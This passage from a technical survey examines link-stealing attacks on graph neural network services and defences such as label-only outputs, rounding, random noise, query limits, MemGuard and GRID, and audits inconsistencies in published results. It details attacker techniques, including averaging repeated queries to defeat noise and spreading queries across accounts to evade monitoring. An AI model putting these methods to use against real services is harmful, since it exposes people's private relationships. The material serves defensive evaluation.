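Comparing groups only by their recall at a low false-positive rate can also be misleading, because a threshold that gives a rate of 1 per cent overall might give 0.2 per cent in one group and 3 per cent in another. Zhong and colleagues therefore prefer average measures, but these can miss the few links that an attacker infers with near certainty. A better solution is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false-positive rate. The owner can also report each group's recall and false-positive rate at the shared threshold that an attacker who ignores the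 groups would use.

The same comparison is necessary after adding a defence, because overall accuracy can look fairly safe while one group remains exposed. On Spammer, randomly adding and removing links before training cut the attack's overall accuracy from 0.641 to 0.558 but barely changed the average gap between groups, from 0.150 to 0.129. With three groups, the gap between the most and least exposed is 1.5 times the average gap, or about 0.19. If the attack did at least as well as guessing on every group, its accuracy on the most exposed one was still about 0.69 or more.

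### What a defence costs

The owner should measure five kinds of cost, each against the same model without the defence.

- Test accuracy is the share of new or held-out nodes for which the model predicts the right class.
- The share of changed labels is the proportion of nodes whose most likely class is different after the defence. It can be high even if accuracy stays the same, because some wrong labels may become right while right ones become wrong.
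- Average distortion is the total change in a node's class probabilities, ignoring signs, averaged over all nodes.
- Calibration is how well the probabilities match reality. Among nodes that the model assigns to a class with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should belong to it.
- Computing time includes any extra work during training, when preparing the defence and for each query. The owner should also check how much of it has to be repeated when the graph changes.

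The defended model's accuracy should also be compared with that of a baseline model that uses only the features and ignores the links. If the defended model is no more accurate, the owner could use the baseline and expose no links. Song and colleagues tested two differential privacy defences on a network of LastFM users. The defended models beat the baseline only at privacy budgets of about 8 or higher, and at those budgets the attacks worked well again.

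Average distortion can look small because a defence leaves most nodes unchanged. On Pubmed, Lou and colleagues altered the predictions for 3,201 of 19,717 nodes, with a distortion budget of 0.4 for each altered vector. The average over the graph could be at most 0.065, even though some users might receive a prediction changed by 0.4. Reporting the largest change and the average among altered nodes would make this clear. The defence took nearly two hours to compute for that graph, even without retraining the model.

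To measure calibration, the owner can sort predictions into bands by confidence, such as 70 to 80 per cent, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error is

Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of nodes in band b and n is the total number of nodes.

Some defences guarantee that no label changes, so accuracy stays exactly the same, but the predictions can still become less useful. Suppose a bank's model gives one account a 95 per cent chance of being fraudulent and another 60 per cent. A defence with a distortion budget of 0.4 could change these to 75 and 80 per cent. Both accounts keep the label "fraudulent", but investigators who start with the highest score would now check the wrong one first. If the bank automatically freezes accounts above 90 per cent, it would no longer freeze the account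 that originally scored 95.

Other systems may also take the prediction vectors as input, for instance to group similar customers, so the owner should test the defence on the tasks that use the predictions. If callers only see a label, changes to the probabilities do not affect them, and the service may not need to return the probabilities.

These measures let the owner compare defences fairly. Lou and colleagues ran each defence at six strengths and plotted the attack's recall against the defence's cost. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the defences until the models had similar accuracy, then compared the remaining leakage. Either method is better than comparing one defence at a mild setting with another at a severe one.

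### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Applying the precision from a balanced test to a whole graph | Blind guessing would have a precision of 50 per cent |
| Relying on AUC alone | The results give no recall at a low false-positive rate |
| Testing only easy unlinked pairs | The attack does much worse on pairs of the same class or two links apart |
| Blaming the model for links that anyone could guess | An attack that uses only the features does just as well |
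| Letting the shadow and target data overlap | The attack weakens once the owner removes the shared nodes |
| Choosing the threshold on the test pairs | The results give the best F1 score from many thresholds |
| Trying only one attack or distance measure | Another simple measure does much better |
| Keeping the old threshold after adding a defence | Recall collapses but AUC hardly changes |
| Overlooking a reversed signal | AUC falls well below 0.5 |
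| Treating lost accuracy as a sign of privacy | The model gets worse but the attack doesn't |
| Relying on one average from one run | The results don't show differences between groups or runs |

It is easy to keep the old threshold by mistake when an attack comes with an already trained classifier. If a defence makes every pair of predictions less similar by the same amount, the classifier may label every pair as unlinked, even though the linked pairs still rank above the unlinked ones.

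A defence can lower a model's accuracy without hiding the links in its training graph, so lost accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. When Zhong and colleagues applied DP-SGD to a GAT trained on the Facebook network, the model's accuracy fell from 81.2 to 72.1 per cent, while the attack's accuracy rose slightly, from 73.4 to 75.3 per cent.

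## Returning less, adding random noise and limiting queries

The easiest defences to apply leave the trained model unchanged. The owner changes only how much each answer contains, how exact it is, or how often a caller may ask. Because these defences need no retraining, an owner will probably try them first. They affect the two families of attack differently, because an attacker who compares the predictions for two nodes needs only one answer per node, while an attacker who measures influence needs to see how the answers change.

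### Returning only the label

Wu, He and colleagues tested a service that returns the predicted class without probabilities. Their attacker writes each label as a row of zeros with a 1 in the position of the predicted class, then adds the rows for the two nodes. A 2 in the sum means the labels match. An attack classifier trained on these sums lost at most 5.8 points of AUC on DBLP and Pubmed, and its results barely changed on the other four datasets.

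The researchers give two reasons. Linked nodes tend to share a label, so a match is already good evidence of a link. The full vectors also added little, because the top probability was usually so high that the others hardly mattered.

The number of classes probably matters too. If a share r of linked pairs and a share f of unlinked pairs have matching labels, guessing a link wherever the labels match gives an AUC of

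(1 + r − f) / 2

On Cora, using the true labels, r is 0.81 and f is about 0.18, which gives an AUC of 0.82. With only three classes, at least a third of random pairs share a class, so the AUC can't exceed about 0.83 even if every link joins two nodes of the same class. The attacker lost most on Pubmed and DBLP, which have three and four classes, the fewest of the six datasets.

However, AUC understates what the attacker loses. Labels divide the pairs into matching and non-matching ones but can't rank the pairs within either group. On Cora, an attacker who flagged every matching pair would get about 4,400 real links and 660,000 false ones. The attacker could shorten that list only by choosing from it at random. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this would find only about 0.5 per cent of the links, whereas Agbaje and Olufowobi found 20 per cent at that rate with full vectors. Wu, He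 and colleagues report only AUC, so their result doesn't rule out a real benefit against someone searching a whole graph. Any benefit would be smaller against an attacker who could use the nodes' features to rank the matching pairs.

In the four-person path A–B–C–D, A and B are in the first class and C and D are in the second. The labels reveal A–B and C–D but not B–C, the link that was hardest to guess from the features.

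Returning only labels also makes influence harder to measure, because a change is visible only when it moves a node into another class. Raising C's feature by 10 per cent changes no node's label. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 changes D's label but not B's. An attacker who can alter several nodes could first move one of them close to the boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to switch its label. Label-only answers would therefore slow an influence-based attack but might not stop it.

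### Returning the top classes

A service can also return only the most likely class with its probability, or only the top few classes. If there are just two classes, this hides nothing, because an answer of "second class, 0.63" for C means the probability of the first class must be 0.37.

With more classes, the caller no longer sees the minor probabilities, which helped Agbaje and Olufowobi find links within a class. Wu, He and colleagues didn't test this option, but their explanation for the label result suggests it would do little against their attacks, which depended mostly on the top probability. An influence-based attacker could still watch how the top probability changes. Until someone tests this option properly, an owner should assume that a top class with an exact probability leaks nearly as much as the full vector.

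Making the probabilities more even doesn't help either. Wu, He and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by 20 before applying softmax, which turns a prediction of (0.98, 0.02) into about (0.55, 0.45). This improved the attack on most datasets, probably because the differences between minor classes became large enough for the attack classifier to use. The softening also removes no information, because an attacker who knows the divisor can recover the original vector by raising each probability to the 20th power and rescaling the results to sum to 1, provided the service returns enough decimal places.

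### Rounding the probabilities

Rounding removes information. The table shows what a caller sees in the four-person model when the service rounds to one decimal place, with the exact outputs in brackets.

| Person | Original features | C's feature raised by 10% | C's feature raised to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 (0.900) | 0.9 (0.900) | 0.9 (0.900) |
| B | 0.7 (0.667) | 0.7 (0.673) | 0.9 (0.933) |
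| C | 0.4 (0.373) | 0.4 (0.380) | 0.6 (0.640) |
| D | 0.2 (0.160) | 0.2 (0.170) | 0.6 (0.560) |

Changing C's feature by 10 per cent leaves every rounded answer the same here, so the attacker learns nothing from it. But the attacker can make larger changes. Raising C's feature from 0.2 to 1.0 moves B's answer from 0.7 to 0.9 and D's from 0.2 to 0.6, which reveals both of C's links. A check for impossible features wouldn't catch this, because the new value is within the allowed range.

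Small changes sometimes remain visible after rounding. With steps of 0.1, a change of 0.01 shows about one time in ten, when the output is close to a rounding boundary. An attacker can trust the changes that do show, because the outputs for nodes beyond the model's reach don't change at all. Rounding therefore lowers the attack's recall but may leave its precision high, and trying changes of several sizes gives the attacker more chances.

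In this example, rounding to one decimal place does not protect against similarity-based attacks. The rounded gaps are 0.2 or 0.3 for linked pairs and at least 0.5 for unlinked ones, so ranking pairs by gap still separates the two groups perfectly. Rounding might help more on a model with many classes, where it would turn most of the small probabilities into zeros.

There is little direct evidence on these defences. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests rounding and output noise on ten datasets, but against attackers who want to copy the model rather than steal its links. Rounding is very easy to try, so an owner can rerun the similarity and influence tests with it switched on. Its main drawback is that close predictions become ties, which matters if investigators work through cases in order of score.

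### Adding random noise

A service can add a fresh random number to each probability every time it answers. When C's feature rises by 10 per cent, D's output moves by 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, an attacker would almost certainly miss that change with a single pair of queries.

But an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating the query and averaging the answers. The standard error of the average is the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of queries, so 100 queries reduce the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The attacker needs one average before the change and another after it, and the error in their difference is about 1.4 times the error in either average.

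| Queries before and again after | Standard error of each average | Standard error of the measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0035 |
| 2,500 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |

With 400 queries on each side, a change of 0.01 is nearly three times the standard error. That is good evidence about one suspected link, but not enough for a search across all pairs of nodes. In a sample of 500 nodes, an attacker who flags every change larger than three standard errors will flag about 340 pairs by chance, compared with about 540 real links in the Russian Twitch samples. Noise therefore means that mapping a whole graph takes many queries, though an attacker who can make large changes needs far fewer. For example, raising C's feature to 1.0 moves D's output by 0.40, which is obvious after one query on each side.

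The owner can prevent averaging by drawing the noise once for each node and reusing it. But D's answer then contains the same error before and after the change to C, so the error cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Noise fixed for each node therefore gives almost no protection against influence-based attacks. The owner could instead draw new noise whenever any input changes, but the attacker can then submit many slightly different inputs and average the answers.

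Fixed noise makes more sense for a service that stores its predictions and looks them up, because callers can't change anything and see only one noisy answer per node. But it is hard to add enough noise to hide links without also making predictions wrong. In the four-person model, suppose the attacker guesses a link wherever two outputs differ by less than 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacker would still identify the link between B and C more than nine times in ten. Raising the standard deviation to 0.2 cuts that to about two in three, but also gives B the wrong label about one time in five.

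A service that returns only labels can add randomness by sometimes returning the wrong one. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests this with 10 per cent of the answers flipped, against attackers who try to copy the model from its labels. The paper's own attack still did better than the other attacks. Flipping 10 per cent of the answers would reduce the accuracy of a two-class model from 80 per cent to 74 per cent.

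### How random noise fares against a stronger attack

Some attacks can work despite noise without repeating queries. *DM4Steal* (Chen, Ma and Zheng, 2024) describes a two-stage attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of model that learns to turn noisy data back into clean data.

1. Use an existing attack, such as LinkTeller, to make a first guess at the graph.
2. Treat the mistakes in that guess as noise and let the diffusion model correct them step by step. The attacker has trained the diffusion model on a known part of the target graph, on a shadow dataset or on both.

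Chen and colleagues tested several defences against this attack on GCNs, using the Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed datasets. One added Gaussian noise with a parameter of 1 to the numbers the model computes for each node. Another added Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, at a privacy budget of 1. A third used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, at a rate of 80 per cent.

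The comparison is clearest when the attacker knows the nodes' features and part of the graph. GraphMI, an earlier attack, searches for a graph that explains the model's answers. Laplace noise cut its average AUC from 0.857 to 0.608, but cut DM4Steal's by only 2.7 points. An owner who tested the noise only against GraphMI would have thought it worked well.

This doesn't prove that the noisy answers still revealed the links. The attacker already had the features and some of the links, and a diffusion model might infer many of the missing links from those. To measure the leak, Chen and colleagues would have needed to run the same attack without the model's answers. Their attack metrics also don't show how accurate the defended models were, so the noise may have been too strong for practical use.

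Dropout also did poorly in later tests by Lou and colleagues. Without a defence, the shadow-dataset attack Attack-1 found about 96 per cent of the linked test pairs on Citeseer. None of the dropout rates they tried brought this below 70 per cent, and retraining with dropout also changed some of the predicted labels. Dropout mainly reduces overfitting, but linked nodes have similar predictions because the model averages over neighbours, and it still does so with dropout.

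### Why MemGuard leaves linked nodes alike

MemGuard chooses its noise more carefully. Its purpose is to prevent membership inference, and it works on one prediction vector at a time:

1. The owner trains a classifier to guess from a prediction vector whether the record was in the model's training data.
2. For each answer, the owner looks for a small change to the vector that makes this classifier as unsure as possible.
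3. The change must leave the same class on top and keep the vector a valid set of probabilities.

Accuracy therefore stays the same. But a node's prediction vector can hide membership and still closely resemble its neighbour's. Suppose two linked nodes have the predictions (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.93, 0.04, 0.03). Both look like the overconfident predictions a model makes for training records, so MemGuard might change them to (0.70, 0.17, 0.13) and (0.69, 0.18, 0.13). The membership classifier can no longer distinguish them as members or non-members, but the total difference between them has fallen from 0.04 to 0.02.

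According to Lou and colleagues, MemGuard protects links poorly because it calculates the noise for each vector separately and ignores how the vectors relate to one another. In their Citeseer tests, Attack-1 still found about 80 per cent of the linked pairs when MemGuard's average distortion was 0.2. To bring that below 70 per cent, MemGuard needed more than twice as much average distortion as their own method, which optimises noise over pairs of nodes. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it leaves about half the nodes unchanged, which lowers its average.

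### Limiting and watching queries

Query limits do little against similarity-based attacks. The attacker of Wu, He and colleagues queries each node only once, as an ordinary customer might.

Influence-based attacks need repeated queries, so limiting queries can restrict them. Suppose an attacker uses LinkTeller to map the links among 500 people, and the service answers at most ten queries about each person. The attacker must use one query to get the original predictions, which leaves nine for altered features. Changing one person at a time, the attacker can test nine people against everyone else, or about 3.6 per cent of all pairs. The limit greatly reduces how much of the whole graph the attacker can map, but finding one person's contacts takes only two queries, and no useful service could set its limit below that.

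A query limit also makes random noise more effective, because the attacker can average fewer answers. With five queries before a change and five after, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 leaves a standard error of about 0.03, which is enough to hide a change of 0.01 in the prediction but not one of 0.40. The combination works best where no single node can move another's prediction far, for instance because most nodes have many neighbours.

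Instead of setting a fixed limit, the owner can watch for LinkTeller's repeated, slightly altered queries, but Wu, Long and colleagues say neither approach comes with a guarantee.

Both can also hinder honest users. A bank that rescores its customers whenever one of them changes address sends almost exactly the suspicious pattern of queries. A per-node limit can block legitimate queries when several users have good reasons to ask about the same person, and a malicious user could deliberately exhaust it. A per-user limit avoids these problems but is easier to evade. The owner should therefore check how often ordinary customers repeat queries before choosing a threshold.

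A determined attacker can spread queries over time or across several accounts, mix them with ordinary requests, or test more than one change at once. Some evidence from a related problem suggests that detectors can miss a careful attacker. *Dagger* (2026), an attack that copies a GNN but doesn't try to steal its links, got past a query-monitoring detector and needed about a twelfth as many queries as the strongest earlier attack.

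Recomputing predictions on a schedule is a more dependable way to restrict comparisons. If a service updates its answers once a night and looks them up during the day, an attacker gets only one comparison every 24 hours, however many accounts they use. On an active graph, that comparison also includes the effects of everyone else's changes since the previous night. However, the answers can be a day old, which may be acceptable for product recommendations but not for stopping a fraudulent payment.

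## Crafting noise that hides links and keeps every label

Unlike MemGuard, GRID (Graph Link Disguise) uses the graph to choose the noise. The owner trains the model as usual, then changes some of the prediction vectors so that linked nodes no longer stand out as unusually similar. Lou and colleagues proposed the method in January 2025 with uses such as healthcare in mind, where even 1 per cent of wrong labels could do serious harm. GRID therefore never changes a label, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

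### Making neighbours look like distant nodes

GRID scores how alike two prediction vectors are by adding their cosine similarity to their correlation. For vectors u and v, cosine similarity is

u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. Two identical predictions score 2, one point from each measure.

GRID doesn't aim to push linked pairs as far apart as possible, because unusually different pairs would stand out too. Instead, Lou and colleagues try to make linked pairs look like pairs of nodes that are n links apart, with n = 3 in their main tests. For each node i that the owner alters, GRID looks for the noise vector s that minimises

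D = Σ sim(vᵢ + s, vⱼ) − Σ sim(vᵢ + s, vₖ)

where sim is the similarity score, j runs over the node's neighbours and k runs over the nodes n links away. The noise must meet three conditions:

- The class with the highest probability stays the same.
- Every probability stays between 0 and 1, and they still sum to 1.
- The absolute changes add up to no more than the distortion budget θ.

Suppose a model predicts (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for a node and (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) for its neighbour. With a budget of θ = 0.4, the owner can move 0.20 of probability from one class to another, because the 0.20 lost and the 0.20 gained both count towards the budget.

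| Change to the node | Prediction | Cosine similarity to neighbour | Correlation with neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.999 |
| Move 0.20 to the third class | (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | 0.923 | 0.899 | 1.822 |
| Move 0.20 to the second class | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.911 | 0.774 | 1.685 |

The first class still ranks highest in every row. The last change would hide this link best, but the right choice for a real node depends on all its neighbours and all the nodes n links away.

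GRID is more limited on a model with two classes. The correlation between two predictions then depends only on whether their labels match, and GRID can't change the labels, so its noise can only affect the cosine half of the score.

The formula also doesn't quite match the aim of making neighbours look like distant nodes. The solver should stop when the two groups are equally similar to node i, but it minimises D, which keeps falling if the neighbours become less similar than the distant nodes. Because the formula uses sums rather than averages, the distant nodes would largely determine the noise for a node with 4 neighbours and 40 nodes three links away.

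Overshooting can reveal the link again. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino, 2025) gives an example with three nodes, a, b and c, where only a and c are linked. Changing the predictions without changing any label raises the distance between a and c from 0.14 to 0.45 and cuts the distance between b and c from 0.42 to 0.14. An attacker who guesses a link wherever the distance is below 0.2 now picks the wrong pair. However, a and c are now the most distant pair, so an attacker who expected the reversal would find the link. The example illustrates a different defence, which adds fake nodes to the training graph, but GRID's formula allows the same outcome.

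### Choosing which nodes to alter

Altering the predictions at both ends of a link can undo the protection. If 0.20 of the neighbour's prediction in the example also moved from its first class to its third, the two predictions would become (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) and (0.52, 0.18, 0.30), and their cosine similarity would return to 0.999. GRID therefore alters the predictions of only a set of core nodes, chosen so that nearly every link has a core node on at least one end.

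1. Estimate the average similarity of nodes n links apart, using up to 1,000 pairs. Call this δ.
2. Compute the similarity of the two nodes at the ends of every link, and sort the links from most to least similar.
3. For each node, add up its similarities to all its neighbours.
4. Go down the sorted list. Skip any link with a similarity below δ, since it already looks like a distant pair. If neither end of a link is a core node yet, add the end with the higher total from step 3.

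In the four-person path A–B–C–D, choosing A and C as core nodes would cover all three links without adding noise to both ends of any of them. But among three people who all know each other, at least two must be core nodes to cover the three links, so at least one link has noise at both ends. GRID doesn't allow for this because it calculates each node's noise from its neighbours' original predictions. Such triangles are common in friendship networks, but none of the five test datasets is a friendship network.

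On Pubmed, altering only the core nodes worked better than altering every node. Attack-6, in which the attacker knows the nodes' features and some of the links, was 68.8 per cent accurate when only the core nodes were altered and 74.5 per cent accurate when every node was. Altering only the core nodes also reduced the computing time from 12.5 hours to 1.9.

### Finding the noise

No quick method is sure to find the best noise for each core node, so Lou and colleagues search for a good solution step by step. They combine D with penalties for breaking the conditions:

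D + Σ λₐ(vₐ + sₐ − v* − s*) + μ Σ sₐ + ν(‖s‖ − θ)

Here vₐ is the probability of class a, v* is the probability of the top class, and sₐ and s* are the noise added to each. The norm ‖s‖ is the sum of the absolute changes. The multipliers λₐ, μ and ν set the size of each penalty.

1. Start with an initial noise vector.
2. Calculate how the total changes with each entry of the noise, and move the noise a small step in the direction that reduces it.
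3. Correct any entry that would push a probability below 0 or above 1, and adjust the noise to meet the other conditions.
4. Raise the penalty for any condition that the noise still breaks.
5. Repeat until the noise hardly changes or the search reaches a maximum number of rounds, which was 20 in the Pubmed timing test.

The label guarantee doesn't depend on finding the best noise. A noise vector of zeros always meets the conditions, so the owner can compare each label before and after adding noise and drop the noise wherever the label has changed. The label condition allows another class to tie with the top one, and software that breaks ties by class order could then return a different label. Requiring a small gap between the top two classes prevents this, but the owner should check the labels again after any rounding.

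On a workstation with a high-end graphics card, the Pubmed run took about two seconds per core node. At that speed, a graph with a million core nodes would take about 25 days. GRID solves for each node separately, so an owner could split the work between machines, but would have to repeat part of the calculation whenever the graph changed.

### Results with a budget of 0.4

Lou and colleagues tested GRID on three citation networks and two chemical datasets, AIDS and ENZYMES. The main tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

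| Dataset | Attack-0 | Attack-1 | Attack-6 | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.942 → 0.691 | 0.965 → 0.732 | 0.981 → 0.711 | 73.3 |
| Cora | 0.930 → 0.685 | 0.942 → 0.728 | 0.964 → 0.704 | 84.8 |
| Pubmed | 0.869 → 0.675 | 0.885 → 0.706 | 0.970 → 0.708 | 81.6 |
| AIDS | 0.701 → 0.592 | 0.729 → 0.589 | 0.979 → 0.739 | 68.5 |
| ENZYMES | 0.631 → 0.564 | 0.745 → 0.602 | 0.891 → 0.681 | 69.0 |

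*AUC before and after GRID against GCNs with n = 3, from Lou and colleagues. Model accuracy is the same before and after.*

The defence reduced the AUC in every case, but the strongest attack still scored about 0.7. Results for three other GNN designs were similar. GRID also weakened Wu, He and colleagues' attack on inductive models. That attack combines predictions with other information, and its AUC on Citeseer fell from 0.910 to 0.670.

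The AUC figures are a better guide than the attack accuracies in the same tables, some of which are inconsistent with the reported recall and precision. For Attack-0 on AIDS without a defence, the preprint gives a recall of 97.6 per cent, a precision of 52.7 per cent and an accuracy of 75.1 per cent. In a test with 1,000 linked and 1,000 unlinked pairs, that recall and precision would mean the attack found 976 of the links and wrongly labelled about 876 unlinked pairs as linked. It would classify about 1,100 of the 2,000 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 55 per cent. The same calculation for the defended model gives 51 per cent instead of the printed 60.1. By this calculation, the attack was barely better than guessing even without GRID, so the 15-point drop in the printed accuracies overstates the defence's effect.

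A smaller budget of θ = 0.1 still cut recall on Citeseer by 12 to 17 per cent across the eight attacks of He and colleagues. Increasing n from 2 to 6 at θ = 0.3 cut Attack-0's recall from 70 to 62 per cent, because the linked nodes then had to resemble more distant and less similar ones. Against Attack-6, also at θ = 0.3, recall was 69 per cent with the combined similarity score, 70 with correlation alone, 71 with cosine alone, and 78 to 80 with measures such as Euclidean distance.

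Attack recall came close to 50 per cent only when θ approached 1. Lou and colleagues describe this as similar to random guessing, but recall alone can't show that. An attack that found half the links with no false alarms would have the same recall. Some of the experiment's starting values also match AUCs elsewhere in the preprint instead of recalls. For Attack-1 on Citeseer, the starting "recall" is 96.5 per cent, but the results table gives a recall of 95.8 per cent and an AUC of 0.965. If the experiment did measure AUC, a final value of 0.50 would mean that the attack had stopped working.

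A budget of 1 leaves little of the original probabilities. For the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the largest change that keeps the first class on top is 0.8. That change gives (0.50, 0, 0.50), where the first class ties with the one that was least likely. An owner who needs that much noise would probably lose little by returning only the label instead.

### Why confident predictions are harder to disguise

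The results may also depend on how confident the model is. A prediction's margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities. Agbaje and Olufowobi prove that if two predictions have different top classes, the absolute differences between their class probabilities add up to at least the sum of their margins.

Suppose two linked nodes have the predictions (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.93, 0.04, 0.03). With θ = 0.4, GRID could change the first to (0.75, 0.23, 0.02), which raises the difference between the two predictions from 0.04 to 0.38. But an unlinked node with the prediction (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) would still differ from the altered node by 1.44. An attacker who compares distances would have trouble telling the linked pair from unlinked pairs of the same class, but could still easily tell it from pairs of different classes.

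The Cora model in these tests was probably much less confident than this. Lou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for linked pairs and 0.63 for unlinked ones. More than four-fifths of unlinked pairs in Cora have different labels, and two confident predictions for different classes have a cosine similarity close to zero. An average of 0.63 therefore suggests that the model spread its probabilities widely, which makes them easier to disguise. The same budget probably wouldn't protect a more confident model as well.

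### Comparisons with other defences

Lou and colleagues compared GRID with five other defences. L2 regularisation penalises large weights during training. Min-max training adds a penalty that makes predictions for training records look like predictions for other records. The other three are dropout, MemGuard and GAP. GAP, a GNN that provides edge differential privacy, is the only one of the five designed to protect links.

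| Defence | Average distortion needed to bring recall below 70% | Recall at an average distortion of 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | 0.868 | 89 |
| Dropout | Never reached | 92 |
| Min-max training | 0.704 | 89 |
| GAP | 0.825 | 79 |
| MemGuard | 0.359 | 82 |
| GRID | 0.147 | 63 |

*Results for Attack-1 on Citeseer, from Lou and colleagues. They list the values without names, so the rows follow the order in their chart. MemGuard's maximum budget of 0.5 fits this order.*

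Most of GRID's advantage over MemGuard disappears if the average covers only the altered nodes. GRID altered 1,569 of the 3,323 nodes in Citeseer, so an average of 0.147 over the whole graph means about 0.31 for each altered node, not far below MemGuard's 0.359. (The count of core nodes must refer to the full graph, because the training graph that Lou and colleagues describe contains only 40 per cent of the nodes, or about 1,330.)

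Average distortion is also a poor measure for the four defences that require retraining. Two models trained from different random starting points predict somewhat differently even without a defence, and this measure treats all of that difference as harm from the defence. It would treat even an improvement in accuracy as harm. A fairer test would first retrain the undefended model several times to see how much its predictions vary.

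The share of changed labels, which is easier to interpret, was zero for GRID and MemGuard and considerable for the others. In a separate test on graph attention networks (GATs), GAP protected links better as its privacy budget shrank, but model accuracy fell to about 60 per cent at ε = 1. However, GAP mathematically limits what any attacker can learn about a link. GRID has no such limit, and Lou and colleagues say that the evidence for its privacy is empirical.

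### The influence-based tests

GRID's formula targets similarity, but Lou and colleagues also tested an adapted version against two influence-based attacks on GATs, LinkTeller and Link-Infiltrator. Link-Infiltrator tests a pair of nodes by adding two new ones. Because the attacker changes the graph between queries, the adapted version recalculates the noise each time from the node's current neighbours.

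| Attack on Citeseer | Defence | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | None | 83.6 | 84.0 | 0.847 |
| LinkTeller | GRID | 58.7 | 75.0 | 0.606 |
| Link-Infiltrator | None | 91.1 | 91.5 | 0.922 |
| Link-Infiltrator | GRID | 64.2 | 83.5 | 0.661 |

*Results with θ = 0.4 and n = 3, from Lou and colleagues.*

Lou and colleagues call GRID's performance here robust, although both attacks still found at least three-quarters of the links. They attribute the robustness to the noise changing between queries, which leads the attacker to mistake it for influence and report links that don't exist.

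The way GRID calculates noise makes this plausible. In a two-layer model, changing one node's features affects predictions up to two links away. With n = 3, each node's noise depends on predictions up to three links from it, so the change can affect noisy predictions up to five links away. An attacker who treats every small change as a sign of a link would therefore get many false alarms. Link-Infiltrator used a threshold of about 0.0009, which is low enough for this to happen. An attacker who knew about GRID would probably raise the threshold.

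The explanation works less well for LinkTeller, which ranks the pairs and predicts links for a fixed number of them. Lou and colleagues gave it the true graph density, so it should have predicted as many links as there were. Precision and recall would then be equal, as they nearly are without a defence. Under GRID, however, a precision of 58.7 per cent and a recall of 75.0 per cent would mean that LinkTeller predicted 28 per cent more links than there were.

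The preprint also gives identical results for two different attacks. LinkTeller's AUCs under GRID on the five datasets are 0.6060, 0.6102, 0.5701, 0.5781 and 0.5790, and the same five values appear for the strongest of the prediction-only attacks by Wu, He and colleagues. At least one set is almost certainly wrong, because two attacks would almost never match to four decimal places on all five datasets.

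The figures for Link-Infiltrator also follow LinkTeller's too closely. The table gives accuracy, precision, recall and AUC for each attack on five datasets, with and without GRID, or 40 pairs of figures in all. In 37 of them, the two attacks differ by an exact multiple of half a percentage point. On Cora, for example, Link-Infiltrator's recall is 8.50 points higher than LinkTeller's both with and without GRID. With percentages given to two decimal places, chance would produce such a difference in about one pair in 50. The preprint doesn't explain this pattern, which is harder to account for than the repeated AUCs, since those could be a copying mistake.

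Lou and colleagues last revised the preprint in May 2025. The IEEE has since published the paper, and according to its public record, the published version was due to become free to read on 12 May 2026. Anyone citing these results should compare the tables in the two versions. Until someone repeats the tests, an owner should treat GRID as untested against influence-based attacks.

### When the attacker knows about GRID

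Lou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack based on Attack-6. The attacker knows that GRID makes linked pairs look like pairs three links apart, so they train the attack classifier to label both kinds of pair as linked.

| Dataset | AUC, ordinary Attack-6 | AUC, adaptive attack | Recall, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.711 | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| Cora | 0.704 | 0.793 | 0.763 |
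| Pubmed | 0.708 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| AIDS | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| ENZYMES | 0.681 | 0.715 | 0.715 |

*Results under GRID with θ = 0.4 and n = 3, from Lou and colleagues.*

They see the result as a sign of GRID's strength because, although the attack's recall rose, its precision fell below 60 per cent. Yet the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose on four of the five datasets. On Citeseer, the attack recovered about 8 of the 27 AUC points that GRID had taken away.

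These numbers also need checking, since the AUC equals the recall on three of the datasets. If the AUCs are right, the adaptive attack partly overcame the defence. If they are wrong, the test gives little evidence of how well GRID resists an informed attacker.

The attack was also weak. It deliberately mislabelled pairs three links apart as linked when training its classifier. An attacker with a shadow dataset could do better by copying the defence. They know all the links in that dataset, so they could run GRID on the shadow model's predictions and train a classifier on the results with the correct labels. The classifier would then learn what linked pairs look like after GRID has altered them.

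An attacker might also exploit the choice of core nodes. GRID skips only links whose ends already have dissimilar predictions, so two unaltered nodes with similar predictions can't have a link. An attacker who could tell which nodes GRID had altered, perhaps because their predictions were unusually uncertain, could rule out many of the pairs that look most likely to be linked. Only a sixth of Pubmed's nodes were core nodes, so about 70 per cent of all pairs contain no core node. If the attacker could identify the core nodes perfectly and GRID had skipped no links, this alone would give an AUC of about 0.85, close to the 0.869 that Attack-0 achieved with no defence. A real attacker would do worse, but an owner can easily test the risk by training a classifier to recognise altered predictions.

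Lou and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may find stronger methods, and leave a proof of protection against them to later work.

### What the labels still reveal

Keeping every label also limits how far the noise can reduce the leak. An attacker can ignore the altered probabilities and guess a link wherever two labels match. On Cora, this gives an AUC of about 0.82 with the true labels. Predicted labels probably match across links at least as often, because the model averages over neighbours. GRID can't lower this attack's AUC at any budget, yet the attacks in Lou and colleagues' main tests scored only 0.685 to 0.728 on Cora. The noise evidently weakened those attacks without removing the information that a simpler one could use.

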